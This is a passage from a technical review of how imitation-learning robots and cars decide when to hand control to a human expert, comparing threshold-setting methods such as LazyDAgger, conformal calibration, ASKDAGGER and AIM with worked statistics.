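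Some systems prevent flicker by never returning control to the learner. In *WISER-RL*, a general-purpose GPT model takes over the first time the uncertainty score passes the threshold and keeps control until the end of the episode. With a human expert, however, one false alarm early in a long task would require the person to do the rest of it.

### LazyDAgger

Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger to make interventions fewer and longer. In their example, a person needs L time units for each switch of control, in either direction, and one unit for each action. Twenty actions take 20L + 20 units when split equally into ten interventions, and 4L + 20 when split into two. If L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40 units.

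Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger requests help when the safety policy predicts too large a discrepancy. SafeDAgger returns control when its prediction falls below the limit, so an error in the prediction can end an intervention too early. LazyDAgger instead compares the learner's proposed action with the expert's actual action, and returns control when the distance between them is below a second, stricter threshold. During training it also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the data include more recoveries.

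On three simulated robots, with trained networks as experts, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, and its learners were at least as good. For one robot, LazyDAgger's total burden on the expert was lower for any switching time. For the other two, LazyDAgger used more expert actions, so the total burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively.

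The two thresholds account for only part of this. Removing the noise made the learner worse on all three robots, and using the predicted distance for the hand-back made it worse on two of them. Hoque and colleagues also raised LazyDAgger's threshold for requesting help above the standard SafeDAgger setting. When they varied both thresholds, the hand-back threshold had fairly little effect on the results, although a stricter one tended to improve the learner and increase the burden on the expert.

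LazyDAgger was then tested on a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person as the expert. The learner had trained on 20 demonstrations and was not updated during the test. Each method had ten trials of at most 15 actions.

| | No help | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |
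| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

If the two gates were equally good, a difference in success as large as 2 against 8 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Neither the gap between thresholds nor added noise can explain the difference, because in this experiment the thresholds were equal and no noise was added. The remaining explanation is the use of the person's real actions to decide when to return control. SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had got the cloth past a difficult stage, and five of its trials ran out of actions.

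The person also took a larger share of all actions under LazyDAgger, 48% compared with 24%. But each successful trial took fewer human actions, about 5 instead of 17. The robot could also wait while the person took over, which a moving car can't do.

Hoque and colleagues added a condition on risk in ThriftyDAgger, which returns control to the learner only if its action is close to the person's and the estimated risk of failing the task is low. The limit on risk is stricter than the one for requesting help. This guards against returning control in a familiar but delicate situation, where the learner may match the person for one step and fail on the next.

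Improving how control is handed back doesn't help if the robot never requests intervention. In both of LazyDAgger's failed cloth trials, the robot didn't request help even though its action was far from correct.

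## Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold might have made LazyDAgger's robot ask for help in those two cloth trials, but it would also have produced more requests in trials that were going well. Whether to lower it depends on how harmful a failure is compared with how burdensome the extra requests are.

Let p_L be the probability of a failure if the learner stays in control, and p_H the probability if the human takes over. A handover is worthwhile if

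(p_L − p_H) × cost of a failure > cost of asking.

If a collision is as bad as 1,000 requests for human intervention, the gate should trigger a request whenever a handover would lower the probability of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The rule subtracts p_H because the human can fail too. In Menda and colleagues' pendulum experiment, even the expert could not recover from some states. Both failure probabilities are 1 in those states, so asking for help achieves nothing, however uncertain the learner is. In an easy state, a person who has just looked up from other work may be more likely to fail than the learner.

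A dropout gate measures neither probability. A standard deviation of 0.104 across the ten steering commands does not mean a 10.4% chance of a crash. A threshold on the spread follows the cost rule only if p_L − p_H rises with the spread and the threshold is set where that difference becomes just large enough to justify intervention. Finding that point directly requires data on failures, which are rare with a good controller.

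### When failures are rare

Suppose a car drives for 100,000 one-second windows, or about 28 hours, and 100 of the windows precede a failure. A gate raises the alarm in 90% of those 100 windows and in 5% of the others. That makes 90 warranted alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are warranted, and one comes about every 20 seconds. (Alarms in neighbouring windows may belong to a single handover, so the person would be interrupted less often than that.)

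Such a gate can still be worth having. If every warranted alarm prevents a failure, it makes about 57 requests for each failure prevented, which is a small burden if the failure is a collision at speed but a large one if it is a crumpled cloth. But this average can mislead anyone choosing between two thresholds. A stricter setting, for example, might catch 60% of the failures and raise a false alarm in only 0.5% of the other windows.

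| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| False alarms | 500 | 4,995 | 4,495 |
| Requests per failure caught | 9 | 57 | 151 |

The loose threshold catches 30 more failures but requires 151 additional requests for each one. It is therefore better only if catching a failure is worth more than 151 requests, not 57.

The share of warranted alarms also changes as the learner improves. If 10,000 of the windows precede a failure early in training, the same gate raises 9,000 warranted alarms and 4,500 false ones, so two thirds are warranted. But an early learner's uncertainty may be less informative. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) trained the same network on between 5% and 70% of the training data from three datasets. The network's uncertainty ranked its errors reliably only above a certain accuracy, which differed between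 datasets. A gate may therefore become good at finding failures only once they are so rare that most of its alarms are false.

### Trying out several thresholds

The simplest method is a grid search, in which engineers run the whole system with several thresholds and keep the one that works best. Menda and colleagues chose the settings of DropoutDAgger this way. The method is suitable only if the trials resemble later use and the failures that happen when a threshold is too high are acceptable. Such failures are harmless in a simulator, but they make the method too dangerous to use on a road.

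A grid search also overstates how well its chosen threshold performs. *TubeDAgger* (2025) compares several gates on simulated robots and reports the reward for each gate and robot at the best threshold found by a search. If five thresholds were equally good and their results differed only by chance, the best of the five would on average look about 1.2 standard errors better than it is. Someone who adopts a published threshold without repeating the search should expect a worse result, because the best value for one robot may not suit another.

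*WISER-RL* takes its thresholds from ROC curves, with a different one for each of four groups of simulated tasks. Drawing such a curve requires recorded failures as well as successes. Choosing a point on it also requires the two costs and the frequency of failures, which the curve does not show. In the example above, both thresholds lie on the same curve, and which is better depends on whether a failure costs more than 151 requests.

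### Quantiles of the scores on expert data

Another method sets the threshold from the expert's recordings, so it needs no failures. It computes the uncertainty score for every recorded state and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, such as the 99th percentile. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) does this for a diffusion policy, with the policy's own training loss as the score. It requests help only after the score has exceeded the threshold for K consecutive steps, and it recomputes the threshold after each retraining.

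The recipe works equally well for dropout, though it requires N passes for every recorded state. In the earlier experiments, retraining changed the scale of the spread. The recipe adjusts for this because the threshold scales in proportion to the scores.

However, choosing a quantile of single-step scores does not set the false-alarm rate for whole runs. The expert needs about 60 steps to stack two cubes in one of Diff-DAgger's tasks. If 1% of steps exceed the threshold independently, 45% of flawless runs contain at least one such step. Requiring three in a row would reduce this to about one run in 17,000. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the true rate lies between these figures and can be measured only on complete runs.

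The recorded states are also the ones the network fits best, so its scores may be higher in new but harmless states. This would produce more false alarms than the quantile suggests. Recordings left out of training reduce this problem, but they still come from the expert's driving, not the learner's.

*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the highest dropout variance on any expert state and recomputes it at each iteration. It uses this threshold to select states in which an estimate of task progress is reliable, not to hand over control. For a gate, the maximum would be risky because one odd recording can determine it. In the obstacle example, the variance in the middle of the road is 0.09. If the recordings included a single state like that, the threshold would be at least 0.09, and the ten steering commands, whose variance is 0.0108,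 would never trigger a request.

On simulated tasks with camera images, Diff-DAgger's average F1 score for predicting failures was 42.7% higher than that of an ensemble gate. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of failures that a gate catches and the share of its alarms that are warranted. But the learners in this test failed in about half of the episodes. A gate that catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes has an F1 score of 0.92 when half of all cases are failures, and 0.03 when one in a thousand is. The result is a poor guide to how many false alarms the gate would raise with a mature controller, which would rarely fail.

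### The moments when people stepped in

A person who supervises a learner already decides when it needs help, so the threshold could be based on their decisions. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues recorded the learner's doubt each time a human driver took control. The learner was an ensemble, and its doubt was a single number that combined the variances of the steering and speed commands. They set the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of these values, because the earlier ones came from learners that differed more from the final one.

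The test of the threshold used a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. In a simulator, the final learner started from states with doubt below the threshold and from states with doubt above it.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

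The threshold clearly separated safer starts from more dangerous ones, but some of the contrast may be artificial. The starts lay up to 6 metres from the median, and each lane was 3 metres wide. If the median is the line between the lanes, some starts were already off the road, and the learner's doubt was probably high there.

Kelly and colleagues also trained a learner on a real car, with simulated obstacles, and used its doubt to map the area around the car. If the threshold is good, points with doubt above it are off the road or inside an obstacle, and the others are free. Across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, the learned threshold was close to the best possible one on every measure they examined. Raising it by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to be marked as safe, and lowering it caused safe areas to be marked as dangerous.

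They left using the threshold as a live gate for future work, and the mean is a questionable choice for one. Suppose a log has twelve entries and the last three are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07. The threshold is their mean, 0.04. At two of these three takeovers, the doubt was below 0.04, so the gate would not have triggered. If the values are spread evenly around their mean, this happens at about half of all takeovers. A threshold set at a low quantile of the log would match more of the human's decisions to take over but raise more false alarms. We can't tell from the log how many more, because it contains no values from moments when the human saw no reason to act.

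The method also assumes that people intervene for reasons that raise the doubt value. A driver who takes over in a familiar but dangerous state adds a low doubt value to the log, which lowers the threshold for every state. There are also fewer takeovers to learn from as the learner improves.

### Learning the threshold by trial and error

Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a threshold by hand for their dropout controllers. They used the cross-entropy method, an optimisation procedure that repeats four steps:

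1. Draw: the software draws a set of thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. Run: for each threshold, the learner controls the system until a disturbance occurs. From then on, the expert (a planning program) takes over as soon as the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, and it keeps control.
3. Score: the run earns 1 for every step after the disturbance in which the learner is in control, plus T for success, where T is the number of steps in the task.
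4. Refit: the software keeps the thresholds with the highest scores and fits a new normal distribution to them.

The planner is better at the task, so without the reward for the learner's steps, the search would set the threshold to zero and the planner would always take over immediately.

In the first test, the controller had to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. During the run, the cart's mass fell from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the scenario. A run succeeded if the pole ended within 15 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. In a version with camera images, a foreign object appeared in the picture instead. The learned thresholds lay between those at which runs succeeded and those at which they failed. In the second test, the simulated rally car met an unfamiliar obstacle while driving at 5 metres per second. With the learned threshold, the planner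 took over in time to avoid it, although the uncertainty rose later than Lee and colleagues wanted.

The paper describes the method as needing "no hand-tuning", but a person still chooses the rewards, which determine how much a crash counts against handing control to the planner. Here, a crash loses as much reward as letting the planner control one whole task. Suppose T is 100, and a higher threshold gives the learner five more steps but lowers the chance of success by four percentage points. On average, the higher threshold gains 5 points of reward and loses 4, so the search selects it. Few people would accept that trade for a real car. Raising the reward for success to 1,000 would reverse the choice, but that would be tuning the threshold by hand through the reward.

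The threshold also depends on the disturbances. Because the learner's steps earn a reward, the search raises the threshold, which delays the handover towards the last moment at which the planner can still recover. A faster disturbance, or an expert who needs a second to react, would require an earlier handover. Lee and colleagues do not report how a threshold learned with one disturbance performs with another.

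The search does not penalize false alarms in ordinary driving. Every run includes a disturbance, and the gate is inactive until it occurs, so a threshold that would trigger every few minutes on an empty road can still get a perfect score. Adding undisturbed runs, in proportion to how common they are in practice, would correct this. To find where failures begin, the search also has to cause them, which largely confines it to simulators.

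### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration needs only successful runs and guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate. Suppose 99 such runs are available and the target is a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. The software finds the highest score in each run, sorts these 99 peaks from lowest to highest, and uses the 95th as the threshold. With n runs and a target of α, it uses the peak at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

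If a new successful run comes from the same source as the old ones, its peak is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old peaks only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% probability. The guarantee therefore holds for any score, including dropout spread, even if it is poorly calibrated.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and the same 5% target. The position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. With 18 runs, the formula also gives position 19, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee the target. Without the correction for small samples, the software might take the 18th of the 19 peaks, which would double the expected rate of false alarms to 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses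 an uncorrected quantile, so it treats its error level as approximate.

A single threshold for the whole run has to exceed the score in the hardest part of a normal run. If right turns always produce a high spread, the gate will miss the same spread on a straight road, where it would be unusual. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the constant threshold simple but conservative, and also considers one that changes over the course of a run. A changing threshold suits a robot arm that repeats the same movement better than a car on varying routes, because two drives have little in common at the same elapsed time.

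The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been collected, so an engineer with only one set can't tell whether its threshold meets the target false-alarm rate. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual thresholds broke the bound even though their average met it. The size of this effect can be calculated for continuous scores. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 44% of calibration sets and 8% for about 9%. With 19 runs and the same target, it exceeds 10% for 14% of sets.

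The method limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the dropout spread is the same in safe and dangerous states, the gate will still meet its guarantee, but it will raise the alarm in about 5% of runs whether they succeed or fail, so the alarm will be useless for predicting failure.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) provides the opposite guarantee, a limit on the share of dangerous situations that occur without an alert. The reasoning is similar, but the method needs examples of danger, which are hard to collect. With 19 failed runs, a threshold just below the smallest of their peak scores would have at least a 95% chance of catching a new failure of the same kind. But if the learner's uncertainty stayed low throughout one of those runs, the threshold would be so low that the gate would request help nearly all the time.

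Collecting successful runs also produces failures. If a learner succeeds in 90% of its attempts, collecting 99 successes takes about 110 attempts, and 11 of them fail with no gate to prevent it.

All these calculations assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a detector for two-armed robots in this way, states that the guarantee does not strictly hold if the surroundings, the operator's behaviour or the hardware change. Retraining also invalidates the guarantee, because the scores then come from a different network that visits different states. In DAgger, every round would need its own calibration runs, so ten rounds at this precision would take 990 successful runs.

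### Deciding what to ask

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use conformal calibration to choose between kinds of help. A diffusion policy proposes ten action sequences for a robot arm, and a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, then estimates how likely each description is to match the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option.

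To calibrate these estimates, Yuan and colleagues collected 80 combinations of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them ambiguous, and marked the correct options. For each example, they subtracted the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option from 1. With a target of 85%, the limit is the 69th smallest of the 80 results. If this were 0.7, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3. What it does next depends on the options that remain:

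- If only one action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user a question, such as which of two bins to use.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and a small additional network learns from the correction.

Asking the person a question in words addresses the earlier problem of an obstacle with two safe sides, where dropout spread can't show whether the controller has two safe options or hasn't learned what to do. Answering a question takes less effort than intervening physically, and the robot requests physical intervention only if none of its own proposals would work.

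Yuan and colleagues compared the share of steps that required a human with two older methods. They counted a question as one step.

| Task | *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup (real robot) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block (real robot) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The comparison with EnsembleDAgger depends on EnsembleDAgger's threshold, since a higher one would have produced fewer requests. The comparison with HG-DAgger doesn't have this weakness, but the two methods are almost equal on the block task.

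After learning from the corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of the cup trials, matching the calibration target. Yuan and colleagues take this as support for their guarantee. But the guarantee covers only whether the correct options are among those the robot keeps, not whether the gripper drops the cup, and it assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate. An 85% success rate over 40 trials is also compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 94%. Results on the other two tasks fell slightly short of the target.

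The method checks the robot's options only two or three times per task, so it does not gate continuous control. Yuan and colleagues recalibrated it after the additional network had learned from the corrections, because the robot's proposals had changed.

### Thresholds that adjust during training

Repeating the whole calibration after every round is laborious, but *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* reports that a fixed threshold on ensemble variance kept triggering requests for help in the same places after the learner had mastered them. Several methods therefore adjust the threshold during training. ThriftyDAgger, for instance, sets its thresholds to meet a budget for human interventions.

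*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović et al., 2025) lets the user specify a target instead. The target can be a sensitivity (the share of the learner's failures that trigger a request for help), a specificity (the share of its correct actions that do not), or a minimum success rate for learner and teacher together. When the learner requests help, it also shows its planned action. The teacher accepts or rejects that action, which shows whether the request was warranted.

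For a sensitivity target, the software updates the threshold in five steps:

1. It selects recent decisions, going back far enough to include a minimum number of known failures (15 in the robot experiments).
2. It shifts the older uncertainty scores to allow for the way that scores have drifted with retraining.
3. It fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of failure for each level of uncertainty.
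4. It uses the curve to guess at random which of the unchecked actions failed.
5. It finds the threshold that would have caught the desired share of all known and guessed failures.

It repeats the last two steps several times and takes the median threshold. The robot also asks for help at random on a fixed share of decisions, because otherwise nobody would check the actions it is confident about. With a target of catching 90% of failures and random requests on 20% of decisions, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures, because the random requests catch a fifth of the rest.

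Luijkx and colleagues tested this with Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digit recognition, using 16 passes and a dropout rate of 0.4. They tried nine targets from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the three measures. Sensitivity and specificity stayed close to every target as the network learned. When the target was a success rate, requests fell as the network improved and reached a minimum once the network met the target without help. Sensitivity also stayed near its target of 0.9 in four simulated pick-and-place tasks and a real one, in which a robot inserted bolts into a model engine. The simulated robots used a different uncertainty score, the entropy of the network's predictions, so the direct evidence about dropout comes only from the digits.

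A sensitivity target limits the share of failures missed, which ordinary conformal calibration does not, but it doesn't limit the number of requests for help. If the score carried no information, the software could still catch 90% of failures by asking for help on 90% of decisions. The method also adapts slowly when failures are rare. At one failure per 1,000 decisions and a sensitivity of 90%, collecting 15 known failures takes more than 16,000 decisions, and the learner may have changed a great deal by then.

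Showing a person the plan for approval works for decisions such as where to pick up a bolt, but steering commands are needed before anyone can approve them. Luijkx and colleagues say that their method does not extend to tasks that require high-rate feedback.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold according to what the expert does after a takeover, which requires no approval in advance. Its score measures how far the network's internal signals depart from those in successful demonstrations, and the threshold starts as a quantile of the peak scores on successful runs. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request for help probably came too late, and the threshold falls. If there was nothing to undo and the learner would have acted like the expert for the first few steps, the request probably came too early, and the threshold rises. Each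 adjustment multiplies the threshold by a fixed factor, for example 0.9 to lower it or 1.1 to raise it. The same adjustment would work with dropout spread as the score.

In tests on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, learners trained on the resulting demonstrations succeeded more often in most settings than those trained with other gates. But the threshold changes only after an intervention, so if it starts so high that the robot fails without requesting help, it stays there and the robot can keep failing in the same way. Random requests for help, like those of Luijkx and colleagues, would give the system a chance to recover, as would lowering the threshold after every failure that occurs without a request.

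The expert's behavior can change as well as the learner's. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses occasional human corrections to update its calibration during use. In one experiment, a person taught a robot to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines and later switched to a zigzag. The robot's uncertainty then rose above the threshold and it began to request help. It never requested help when the teacher's behavior stayed the same. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did not detect the change because their uncertainty estimates did not account for the person's current behavior.

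## Whether uncertain states are the dangerous ones

Every way of setting a threshold assumes that the score is higher where the learner needs help. This could be false even if the score measured missing training data perfectly, because an unfamiliar state can be safe and a familiar one dangerous. The argument for a dropout alarm therefore needs its second premise, that the states with little training data are the ones where the learner fails dangerously.

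A state is *unfamiliar* if the training data contain little like it. The learner is *wrong* in a state if its action differs noticeably from the expert's. A state is *dangerous* if a wrong action there causes harm before anyone can correct it. The last column of the table assumes that dropout spread is high in unfamiliar states and low elsewhere, as intended.

| Situation | Unfamiliar | Wrong | Dangerous | Help needed | Request |
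|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A straight, empty road in a new town, where the learner steers correctly | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| A wide, empty road from the recordings, where the learner keeps 20 cm further left than the expert would | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A narrow gap between parked lorries, which the learner has often practised and steers through correctly | no | no | yes | no | no |
| The same gap, but the learner turns in too early | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

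The last row describes a confident failure, like the earlier case in which the learner drives straight at an obstacle that the expert passes sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Lowering the threshold does not fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch such a failure also makes the controller request help in every ordinary state where the spread is higher.

Some cases like this are compatible with the premise, provided that the controller is wrong and in danger more often in unfamiliar states than in others. Kelly and colleagues linked ensemble doubt to collisions, and Cui and colleagues linked UAIL's dropout score to driving infractions. But neither result shows that uncertainty is the best available signal, or that it identifies when an expert would want to take over.

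### Learning when an expert would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou, in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, do without an uncertainty estimate. Their method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), trains a second network to estimate how likely an expert would be to intervene. The network gives a score Q(s, a) to each action a in a state s, and training pulls the score towards three targets:

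- −1 for an action that the expert took during an intervention
- +1 for the learner's own action in the same state, if its squared distance from the expert's action exceeds a limit ε
- 0.99 times the highest score of any action at the next step, for every recorded step, whoever was in control.

With the third target, the score at each step also reflects danger at later steps. If some action at one step has a score of 1, training pulls the score one step earlier towards 0.99 and the score 50 steps earlier towards about 0.61. The learner can therefore request help before it reaches the point where it would go wrong, whereas the variance of its actions describes only the current state.

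The learner requests help when the score of its planned action is above the 95th percentile of scores in states it has visited while in control. It gets control back when its action is within ε of the expert's. The software sets ε to the average squared distance between the learner's and expert's actions in the intervention data. To provide the first data, the expert watches two whole runs and intervenes at will.

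The +1 labels apply only while the learner still disagrees with the expert, so the score falls in states the learner has mastered. The percentile threshold partly offsets this drop, because if new states scored like the stored ones, about 5% of them would trigger a request however good the learner had become.

Cai and colleagues use two runs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, to illustrate the problem with ensemble variance. In the first, with a novice learner, the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert judged that an intervention was necessary, but the variance stayed below its threshold. In the second, a more proficient learner approached a curve that the expert judged it could handle, but the variance triggered a request anyway. AIM's score matched the expert's judgment in both runs.

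These are two chosen moments, so they don't show how often variance is wrong. The plotted curves are also running averages over 20 steps, which would reduce a three-step spike in variance to 15% of its height. A gate that used the raw values might have triggered for the turning car.

The main experiment measures what the learner gains from the requests. The learner drove through heavy traffic on 50 training maps, controlling steering and acceleration, and then drove alone on 50 different maps. Each method could use 2,000 *expert-involved steps*, the steps that require the expert's attention. For human-gated methods, such as PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), which learns from interventions, these include every step the expert watches.

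| Method | Expert actions | All training steps | Success rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

AIM almost matched the expert's success rate of 0.84. Its lead over the two uncertainty-based gates is too large to be chance, since the standard deviations across five training runs were between 0.03 and 0.09. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the learner must navigate a series of doors, AIM succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for EnsembleDAgger and 42% for ThriftyDAgger, and it used a fifth as many expert actions.

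Two figures are inconsistent. A learner that reaches the destination in 60% of runs should complete at least about 60% of the distance on average, but EnsembleDAgger reports 54%. The figures may come from different versions of the learner.

EnsembleDAgger used a fixed variance threshold of 0.001, and the paper gives no results for other values. At this threshold, the expert was in control for 55% of the steps, so the budget of expert actions ran out after only 3,600 steps. A higher threshold would have spread the same number of expert actions over more varied driving.

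In an ablation without the third target, AIM's success rate fell to 0.57, slightly below EnsembleDAgger's. This suggests that a learned estimate of when the expert disagrees was better than variance only when it also took future steps into account.

The experiment does not show how well a dropout gate would work with a human expert. Its uncertainty-based gates used ensembles of five networks instead of dropout. Cai and colleagues did no human study, and their expert was a neural network they had trained for 20 million steps. During the first two runs, this network intervened whenever its action was too far from the learner's. AIM therefore learned to predict the result of a distance test like SafeDAgger's, which detects when the learner is wrong, whether or not it is in danger.

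Cai and colleagues also compared the learners in states they call safety-critical, which comes closer to measuring danger. A state counts as safety-critical if the vector of the expert's steering and acceleration values is longer than 0.5, and they describe such states as sudden braking or sharp turns. Before long, AIM's learner deviated from the expert in a smaller share of these states than the learners trained with the uncertainty-based gates. But full acceleration on an empty road also produces a vector longer than 0.5, so the definition includes some states that aren't dangerous.

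### Failure detectors on current robots

Other researchers directly check whether a failure signal is higher in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. In Diff-DAgger, for instance, Lee and colleagues found that a diffusion policy's training loss predicted failures better than ensemble disagreement.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared nine scores on four simulated manipulation tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some scores measured how unusual the camera images and robot positions were, and others measured how jerky or inconsistent the planned actions were. The comparison did not include dropout or ensembles. The researchers left out ensembles because they require a lot of computation and because earlier work had found that a novelty score requiring less computation worked better.

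The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. An alarm that ignores its input gets 50%. The best method in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Different methods were best in different settings, so the accuracy of one chosen in advance would likely be somewhat lower. The most consistent method was a learned measure of how unlikely an observation is, which was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

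Novelty did predict failure, which supports the premise, but the tests on real robots also showed the premise's limit. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs in familiar conditions, then changed the scene, for example by crumpling the towel and placing a blue spatula next to it. Several scores then marked nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds based on successful runs in the changed scene worked better, but collecting those runs requires trying the robot there first.

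Many newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector trained on such a model's internal signals from both failed and successful runs. The tests included tasks the detector had not been trained on. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests failure-detection scores on 6,000 simulated runs in which object positions, surroundings or object appearance had changed.

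The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. The two columns come from different robots and tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Signal | *SAFE*, new tasks | Lee and Har, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on failures and successes | 0.78 | – |
| Disagreement between copies with perturbed weights | – | 0.87 |
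| Entropy of the sampled hand positions | – | 0.84 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Random network distillation | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Distance to clusters of earlier states | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Probabilities of the model's output tokens | 0.54–0.62 | – |

*Random network distillation* measures novelty by training one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. The trained network's error tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs. In the *SAFE* comparison, this score used both failed and successful runs. Another distance-based score that used both reached 0.74, ahead of action variance, so the table doesn't show that novelty is always the weaker signal. Information about earlier failures helped, and a score based on uncertainty alone can't use it.

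Neither comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which Lee and Har note isn't directly suited to models pretrained without dropout. Their own method, the closest to it in these tests, makes four copies of the network with small random changes to some of the weights, then measures how much the actions of the copies and the original differ. Each copy keeps its changes for a whole run, and all of them start from the same generation noise, so the differences come only from the weights.

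The area averaged 0.87 but varied widely. It was 0.64 when objects moved in the suite of tasks that involves picking out different objects, and 0.96 in the easiest case. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs in familiar conditions, balanced accuracy averaged 76%. That average would mean the gate caught 57% of failures if false alarms stayed at 5% after the scenes changed, or 76% if they rose to 24%.

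The size of the weight changes also mattered. On a real arm that had to put a cup in a box, the area under the curve was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.40 at 0.3, where successful runs tended to score higher than failed ones. Lee and Har chose the strength using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so their method needed some failures on this robot even though it needs no extra training. A dropout rate may need the same kind of check, since it also controls how much the altered networks differ from the original.

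With the chosen strength, the arm then had to pick up a black cup after training on a green one. Random network distillation detected failures best, with an area of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for weight perturbation and 0.80 for action variance. Lee and Har suggest that novelty is more closely related to failure when a robot has only one narrow task. If all successful runs look alike, a run that looks different has probably gone wrong. On a road, where successful drives differ greatly, novelty is a much weaker sign of failure.

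Some detectors therefore combine action uncertainty with another signal. *ReAP* (2026), which proposes a monitor that predicts the consequences of planned actions, describes one earlier system that adds novelty and another that adds a vision-language model's check on progress.

### Hard tasks and hard moments

A score can also have a high area under the curve because it separates difficult tasks from easy ones. Suppose a robot always fails at opening drawers and always succeeds at moving cups. A score that is high for every drawer and low for every cup would have a perfect area of 1, but so would a list of difficult tasks, and neither would help predict which attempts at a partly mastered task will fail.

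In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They used ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting scenes each and ran the robot three times from every scene. They compared a new score, which measures how far the network's internal signals are from those in the training data, with seven existing scores, including disagreement between two separately trained networks. They discussed dropout but did not test it.

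Across tasks, the rank correlation between average uncertainty and failure rate was 0.75 for the best measure of disagreement and 0.77 for one version of the distance score. But the uncertainty scores mostly reflected which tasks had little data, and simply counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82.

Within tasks, the scores were barely better than guessing at predicting failure. After ten rounds of additional training, the area under the curve was 0.55 for disagreement and 0.61 for the best distance score. The scores did poorly partly because about 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated runs from the same scene, which no score computed from the starting scene could have predicted.

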